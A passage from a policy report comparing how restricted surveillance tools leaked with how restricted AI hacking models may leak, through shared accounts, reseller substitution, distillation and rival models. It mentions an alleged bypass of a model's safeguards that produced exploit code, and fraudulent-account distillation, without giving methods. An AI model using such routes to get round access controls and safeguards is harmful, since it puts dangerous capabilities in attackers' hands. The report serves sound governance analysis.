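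The researchers then tested three popular services in detail. Each offered the same eight models, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for a total of 24 combinations. The researchers used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. Another three passed but gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's.

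Some of the differences would matter to anyone relying on the answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time when the researchers used it directly, but what was supposed to be the same model was right only about 37% of the time through the unofficial services.

A failed fingerprint test suggests but doesn't prove that a service has substituted another model, because the method is probabilistic. Zhang and colleagues don't extend these results to the other 14 services, which they didn't test in the same way. They chose the three partly for their popularity, so less-used services could be better or worse. The safest conclusion is that a buyer on this market has a good chance of paying for one model and getting another.

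This makes resale a smaller leak than the sellers' advertisements suggest. But ten of the 24 showed no substantial sign of substitution, so some buyers probably did get the real model. The study also doesn't measure how many people use these services for work other than research, and most customers don't publish papers.

None of the audited models was restricted like Mythos. Claims that resellers have sold access to Mythos remain unconfirmed, and buyers have good reason to doubt such offers. A dishonest seller can charge more for a famous model that few people have used, and buyers who haven't used it would struggle to recognise a fake.

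### Copying a model through its answers

When a developer closes an account, anyone who bought access through it loses that access, but an outsider who has distilled the model could still use the distilled version.

Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people trained models to imitate the outputs of older commercial language services. Users who saw only the answers would have found it hard to tell the copies from the originals, but those models were much simpler than today's. A copy of a modern model may do well on the kinds of question its makers collected and still fall short on long hacking tasks, where it has to try something, see what happens and change its plan.

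Resale makes distillation harder to detect. A developer looking for a customer who collects answers in bulk sees only the reseller's account, where that customer's requests are mixed with everyone else's. A company that trains on answers from an unofficial service also risks imitating a cheaper model substituted for the one it paid for.

Anthropic's rules for Mythos offer some protection, because a security firm's clients see only finished results and can't collect the model's raw answers in bulk. But the firm's own staff can, and Anthropic would have to notice this in its records. It may have no records for customers exempt from data retention.

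Even when a company has clearly distilled a rival's model, it is hard to say how much this helped, because the company's own research, good engineers and reading of published papers also contribute to the model. To measure the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the model again without the copied answers and compare the two. Outsiders can't do that, and the company has little reason to.

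The UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, a Chinese model with similar hacking ability would have appeared roughly between August and November 2026. Mythos may have been further ahead than usual, in which case a comparable model would take longer. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

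When another developer matches Mythos Preview, who gets the capability depends on how that developer releases its model. OpenAI also restricts its best hacking tools, so its progress ends Anthropic's monopoly without giving the capability to everyone. DeepSeek, however, has published the weights of its models. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, people can use that capability without passing Anthropic's identity checks, and no company or government can withdraw the model.

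### The AI cases by route

The AI cases can go in the same kind of table as the surveillance cases.

| Case | Route | Time to first known leak | Outsiders reached | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Shared or stolen access | Same day as the announcement | A handful of people | Yes |
| Alleged bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Misuse by a permitted user | Within three days of release | Unknown; Anthropic disputes that it mattered | Yes, by blocking the method or the user |
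| Claude and ChatGPT in China | Diversion through resellers | By 2025 for unofficial services in general | Unknown; researchers used such services in at least 187 papers | Yes, one account at a time |
| Distillation | Misuse, then replication | Depends on the model | The company that trains the copy, and its users | The account, but not the copy |
| Rival models | Independent replication | About four to seven months for Chinese models on cyber tasks | Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights | Not after publication |

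The bypass is the hardest case to classify. It is closest to misuse by a permitted user, because a member of the public who gets around Fable's safeguards is allowed to use Fable but not to use it for hacking. However, the bypass gives the user abilities that the company meant to withhold, whereas in the Flock cases, a police officer who tracks a former partner is using the system as designed.

None of these cases involved theft of a model's weights. Such a theft would be the AI equivalent of what Peter Williams did at Trenchant, and it would be much worse than the breach in April, because Anthropic couldn't cut off the thief's access. A large model's weights take up far more space than exploit code, so copying them should be easier to notice, and running the model requires expensive computers.

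But Mythos Preview is only eight months old, so the lack of a known theft isn't very reassuring. If someone had copied the model in April and Anthropic took as long to notice as Trenchant did, Anthropic wouldn't find out until the autumn of 2028.

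## What does the surveillance record imply for restricting dangerous AI capabilities?

Surveillance tools leaked for reasons that mostly apply to AI, so developers should expect restricted AI capabilities to leak too. They will most likely leak through borrowed accounts or rival models, and a developer can close only the accounts. Restriction therefore mainly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it.

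### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting leaks runs as follows:

1. Surveillance tools sold only to approved users leaked.
2. They leaked because many people held them, outsiders would pay well for them, sellers earned more by admitting more users, few people checked what users were doing, and outsiders could build equivalents cheaply.
3. Restricted AI has the same features.
4. Restricted AI will therefore leak too.

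The known cases show that restricted tools can leak, but not how often they do. An AI developer can plan for leaks without knowing their frequency. Trenchant sold only to the US government and its allies and kept its most sensitive code off the internet, yet its general manager stole that code. An AI developer can't assume it will do better.

Each of the five causes is plausible, but they don't all apply to every case. Money tempted Peter Williams, while the officers who tracked former partners had nothing to sell. Weak checks let a sheriff pass off an insurance policy as a court order, but they don't explain the fake phone masts, which outsiders built themselves. Nobody has compared these tools with similar ones that didn't leak, so we can't say how much each cause contributed.

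The list also omits that governments misused spyware mainly because they controlled the agencies that should have investigated them. Stricter checks on buyers would not have stopped these governments from getting spyware, because the rules existed to allow sales to governments.

AI shares some of the five causes more fully than others. The number of holders is already growing, with access to Mythos widening from about fifty organisations to individual freelancers in six months. Outsiders also want access badly enough to cheat. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. That is fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could match.

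AI developers have a financial incentive to sell access widely, but turning away a doubtful applicant probably costs them less than it would have cost First Wap. First Wap's business depended on its restricted tool, while AI developers also sell general models to everyone else. The cost could rise if restricted products became a large part of their income. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public and want to show investors fast growth, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Yet OpenAI said that same week that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model.

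Checking a user's purpose may be harder for AI than it was for surveillance. A case number shows roughly why an officer looked up a car. But a security engineer and a thief may ask a model for the same thing, such as a "proof of concept", code that shows a flaw is real. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the alleged bypass behind the US government's June order got Fable to write such code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

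So the argument mostly holds, but it doesn't account for how much damage a leak would do. An outsider with a borrowed login and one with the model's weights each count as one leak, though the second could be far more dangerous.

### What hosting makes possible

Besides monitoring, changing or withdrawing a hosted model, a developer can make it refuse a request, which no cell-site simulator can do.

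Shevlane gives an early example of a limit built into a hosted tool. Google's image-recognition service could recognise only the faces of certain celebrities, and Google also restricted who could use that feature. A stalker who borrowed an account could not have used it to identify a victim outside that group.

A hacking model can't have such a clean limit, because its useful and harmful uses overlap. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that users can get around both trained refusals and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. It suggests giving defenders a narrower model, perhaps distilled from a larger one, that does one kind of security work and little else. Someone who got hold of it could still use it for hacking, but not to help design a pathogen. Researchers have not yet shown that they can remove a model's other abilities and keep it useful.

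Hosting a model does little to establish who is behind an account. The Atlantic Council reports that OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely links to China's military, but US export law doesn't stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services. These sales aren't leaks if the developers' own rules allow them, but they resemble QuaDream's use of a reseller outside Israel. The Atlantic Council draws the same lesson, that rules based on lists of countries and companies can't keep up with firms that can set up new subsidiaries.

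It recommends that sellers find out who ultimately owns each reseller and business customer, and that governments track the people who run restricted firms as well as the firms' names. These checks would help most against diversion, and less against an employee of a respectable company who lends out a login.

### What makes AI harder to contain

Stolen model weights would be worse than a stolen exploit, because a thief could use a hacking model to look for new flaws after every round of fixes. Each exploit in the Coruna kit depends on a particular flaw, so Apple could make the kit useless on updated phones by fixing those flaws. A stolen model would lose value only as defenders used better models to find new flaws first.

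Withdrawing a general model also disrupts more unrelated work. NSO Group can disconnect a police force and take away only a phone-hacking tool, but when Anthropic switched off Fable, people lost a tool they also used for ordinary work. A developer will probably hesitate longer before withdrawing a general model.

The biggest difference between AI and surveillance tools is that AI makes it easier to replicate restricted capabilities independently, including surveillance tools. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* makes this argument about spyware. In May 2026 Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day flaw. Spyware vendors depend on a steady supply of such flaws, and the scarcity of people who can find them has helped keep the industry small.

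If AI does more of the work of building surveillance tools, existing vendors can produce more, new ones can start with less money, and some governments may build their own tools instead of buying them. Lower costs would also weaken sanctions, because a vendor that spends less is harder to bankrupt.

This is convincing about costs, but the evidence that AI has already given more people access to such tools is weaker. The Atlantic Council points to Coruna and DarkSword, two exploit kits that reached criminals who could not otherwise have afforded or built them. But those criminals used exploits that other people had written, so the kits are better evidence of leakage than of AI's effects.

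Attackers may not need the best models. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). Restricting the strongest model does not prevent crimes that a weaker one makes possible.

### Time bought for defence

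The clearest example of using restriction to gain time is only days old. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a software update can't fix them unless it replaces the method. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards institute, NIST, has already published standards for it, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards.

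The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

At the same time, they publicised the remedy, which is to switch to post-quantum cryptography. On 2 December the government urged organisations to switch faster, and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they are now aiming for the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

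The FBI's secrecy about cell-site simulators protected a weakness that police wanted to keep using, so officials had little reason to press for repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are keeping quiet about the attack while urging everyone to make it useless.

Even so, other researchers now know from the announcement that AI can find weaknesses of this kind, and a rough idea of where to look can be enough to rediscover a software flaw. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third might as well, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones. But without the announcement, most organisations would have had no reason to hurry.

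Outsiders can't check whether the companies have left enough time to replace the affected cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster is imminent, but that statement comes from the few people who have seen the findings. Replacing the cryptography also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, if the weaknesses ever make it possible to decrypt them.

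In July, Anthropic had openly published an earlier set of attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers using Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and found a new way to attack a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving criminals a system to break into. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already choosing replacements.

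Cryptography is an unusually favourable case because the replacement already exists. Ordinary software has no single replacement, so defenders must find and fix its flaws one by one. In August more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calls this period the "defenders' window". Some signatories sell the tools they want others to use, but a limit of months is believable because other models are not far behind the leading ones.

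Some of that time could go into changes that outlast any single model. The Atlantic Council recommends moving important software to programming languages such as Rust, which prevent classes of memory errors that spyware relies on. That would protect people from both Pegasus and AI-built exploits, but rewriting old software takes far longer than a few months.

### Design choices and what they cost

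The surveillance cases suggest eight rules for a developer that restricts a dangerous capability.

| Design choice | Main route it addresses | Case that suggests it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit few holders | Misuse; shared or stolen access | Flock's 140,000 users | Many defenders wait or go without |
| Hand out no copies | Theft | Trenchant's exploits | Researchers can't freely inspect or adapt the model |
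| Bind each account to a verified person | Shared or stolen access | Detectives' shared Flock logins | Delay, and exclusion of people without the right papers |
| Hold contractors to the same rules | Shared access; diversion | The Mythos Preview breach; T-Mobile's resellers | Fewer and more expensive contractors |
| Have someone independent of sales read the logs | Misuse, including distillation | Flock's unread logs | Staff time and loss of confidentiality |
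| Set an expiry date | Misuse; stolen access | New York officers who kept using Clearview after the trial contract ended | Repeated paperwork, and lapses at bad moments |
| Report leaks publicly | All | Securus, which a newspaper exposed | Embarrassment, and possible hints to attackers |
| Let an outside body approve users | Diversion; misuse | Clearview's free trials | Slower decisions, and another body to trust |

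Limiting the number of holders helps because the chance of at least one leak rises quickly as the group grows. It needn't limit the number of people who benefit as much. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a scheme in which the owner of a very capable model, perhaps a government, lets almost nobody use it directly but runs simulated attacks for other organisations. A hospital would get a list of its weaknesses without getting a hacking tool. But the operator would have a record of every tested organisation's weaknesses, which would make it an attractive target.

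Contractors matter because small organisations often can't run these models themselves. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, schools and water companies partly through the firms that manage their security, which makes those firms responsible for some of the oversight. It cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of the remote management software such firms use to look after clients' computers accounted for 26% of detections. A developer that vets the hospital but not the firm would therefore miss a likely route for attackers.

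A passport check confirms an applicant's identity but not what they intend to do with the tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that a developer first decide which uses deserve access and then vet applicants against that policy, much as banks and gene-synthesis companies check their customers. For the most dangerous biological tools, Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest asking for funding documents and contacting a second person at the applicant's institution who knows the project. Securus could have stopped the Missouri sheriff with much less checking than this. The fuller checks need trained staff, though, and a laboratory with high turnover may struggle to maintain them for years.

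Many legitimate users don't want their logs read. A security firm, for example, may be unwilling to reveal its clients' weaknesses. A partial solution is to start with records that reveal little, such as login attempts and the number and timing of requests. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests using encryption that allows some analysis of data without decrypting it, and protected areas of a processor that keep data separate from the rest of the computer.

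It also notes that a developer could win customers by monitoring them less than its competitors do. Voluntary rules would then tend to weaken, which is a good reason to set a minimum standard for every developer.

Time limits on access work best when access ends with the task it was granted for. A team could keep its access until it had found and fixed the serious flaws in one piece of software, then apply again for the next. Emergency work needs a longer term or quick renewal, so that a hospital's access doesn't lapse during an attack.

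Public reporting would help fill the largest gap in the surveillance record, which is that nobody knows how often restricted tools leak. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting for the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). For the reports to show how often leaks happen, developers would have to include borrowed logins as well as disasters, and publish how many approved users they have. A developer could delay a report until it had closed the borrowed account, so that the report didn't help anyone else get in.

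With outside approval, the people who profit from a sale don't decide whether the buyer qualifies. An independent body could accredit security experts for every developer at once, and developers wouldn't be judging applications from their own competitors. The body would have to explain its refusals and hear appeals, because otherwise it would be no more accountable to applicants than the developers are.

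None of these choices stops a rival from training an equivalent model. In biology, restricting the training data might slow rivals down. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with the skills and computing power can recreate a model from its code and data, but good data on pathogens are scarce. Clearview and PimEyes, by contrast, could collect their photographs from the open internet.

### Four positions on who should have access

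OpenAI is the most prominent advocate of giving defenders access first. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced hacking abilities should be widely available to defenders but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Baker's plan for cybersecurity, which OpenAI published the same month, predicts that such abilities are unlikely to stay concentrated. If that is right, keeping them from defenders for long achieves little. In May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked the national cyber director to widen controlled access for trusted defenders.

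The weakness of this position is that "defender" describes what someone is doing at the time. The police officers who used Flock to look up their former partners had been defenders until then. A programme that puts defenders first therefore needs to keep checking people after it admits them.

Supporters of government licensing want public officials to decide which models are safe to release. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft law that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines mandatory government testing with identity checks and access that developers can revoke. It also suggests liability as a possible alternative, which would give developers a financial reason to keep improving their safeguards.

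*Governing AI R&D* (2025) defends two stronger powers, requiring approval for dangerous AI and classifying dangerous research, and describes the legal obstacles to each in the United States. Limits on how agencies make rules make it hard to require approval. Classifying research is harder still, because courts presume that a ban on speech before publication is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

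The record on export licences only modestly supports this position. Israel's licensing decisions affected most of the known spyware trade, but many of the licensed buyers misused what they bought. Licensing might work better when officials judge a developer's safeguards than when they predict how a foreign government will behave.

The main proposal for biological AI tools is managed access. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, divide the tools into four levels of risk. Anyone may have a copy of a tool at the lowest level, such as a model that scores whether proteins will interact. A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data is at the highest level. A user needs a specific approved project to get a copy of that model, but only a legitimate reason to use it through a hosted service. At the middle levels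 too, the requirement for hosted use is one step less strict than the requirement for a copy.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) explains why biology has to rely so heavily on vetting people. Filters on requests and outputs work poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a dangerous design may look harmless. The paper proposes three tiers of checks modelled on rules against money laundering. But managed access is still mostly a plan. Jaime Yassif of NTI says the organisation's next steps include working with partners on a platform to demonstrate it.

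The case for open release is strongest for tools that can do little harm. Carter and Butchello would release those fully, and *Asymmetry by Design* recommends open access for low-risk hacking abilities because it encourages innovation and reaches defenders that no company would think to invite. The Chinese company Moonshot goes further and publishes the weights of models that can do serious security work.

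Openness also has scientific value, because other researchers need to examine a model to reproduce its results and build on them. Google DeepMind chose a compromise for AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

Nobody can take back published weights. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts stricter limits on releasing weights for this reason but rejects permanently closing off the most advanced models. It proposes basing restrictions on how irreversible a release is and how much risk the evidence shows. That seems right, and it means a developer could safely offer a model as a hosted service well before publishing its weights.

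### Does restriction shut out defenders?

The dispute over excluded defenders peaked in June, after a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures in *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, and the letter had nearly 150 soon afterwards.

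The signatories argued that the alleged bypass only let people check code for flaws, which defenders do every day. They also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's less advanced models and Moonshot's freely available Kimi 2.7 could do the same work. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos distinguished between the two suspended models. He said that Fable could not search the whole Linux kernel for flaws, and that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully automatic attack.

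Even some opponents of the order criticized the letter. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer complained that some signatories were now playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos if the order were lifted.

Korman's point applies to structured access in general. If only large companies can use the best tool, everyone else has to wait for them to fix shared software, and nobody may ever look at the software that only a small hospital uses. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang," in which defenders who have never worked with the latest capabilities will be badly prepared if an adversary steals or builds them.

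Vetting can also favour people whom a developer already recognises. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to disadvantage newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. One expert they interviewed wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to assess applicants' information. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, is planning managed access for its own AI system and calls reaching responsible users everywhere a key challenge. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* makes a similar point about allies. Denying Japanese defenders access could also endanger American forces, because American bases in Japan rely on local power and water.

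Developers have responded partly with funding. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services around the world. That should help a water company that couldn't afford the tools or didn't know how to use them, but it doesn't help a competent researcher who fails the vetting.

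Whether restricting a capability is worth the loss to defenders depends largely on what attackers can already get. If Kimi 2.7 could do everything the June bypass allowed, blocking Fable deprived defenders of a tool while hindering attackers almost not at all. Limiting access to an ability that only Mythos has, by contrast, gives defenders a head start. Developers could regularly try the restricted tasks on the best freely available models and open access to any task those models can do.

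### Does restriction concentrate power?

Approved users did most of the documented harm with government-only spyware, and approved users of restricted AI could do the same. A government with exclusive access to a model that finds software flaws could use it to break into journalists' phones without buying spyware from NSO Group. Restricting access also gives the developer power. Anthropic, for example, can end anyone's access to Mythos at its sole discretion.

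Letting governments set the access rules, as Shevlane suggests, would reduce the companies' power but could worsen misuse by governments. In June the US government forced a withdrawal without explaining its security concern in writing, and Stamos called that "closer to China than what I recognize as the United States".

General release would not solve the problem either. A security service with thousands of staff would get more out of a freely available hacking model than a journalist would. Release would help the company that makes the journalist's phone find flaws, but a restricted programme can also give that company access, as Anthropic did with Apple.

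A more promising reply is to strengthen the institutions that oversee the approved users. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announces an initiative to give oversight bodies the expertise and tools to examine how governments use AI for national security. Expertise would help, but the committees and prosecutors who investigated spyware mainly lacked evidence. Paragon offered a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against an Italian editor, but the company says the Italian authorities declined, and the logs were on the customer's own server.

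A hosted model could remove that obstacle if the law let a court or parliamentary committee get the logs directly from the developer, because the agency under investigation couldn't refuse to hand them over. But the developer would also have a record of everything the agency had asked the model, and few intelligence services would accept that from a foreign company. Many would insist on running the model on their own computers, where the developer couldn't see how they used it.
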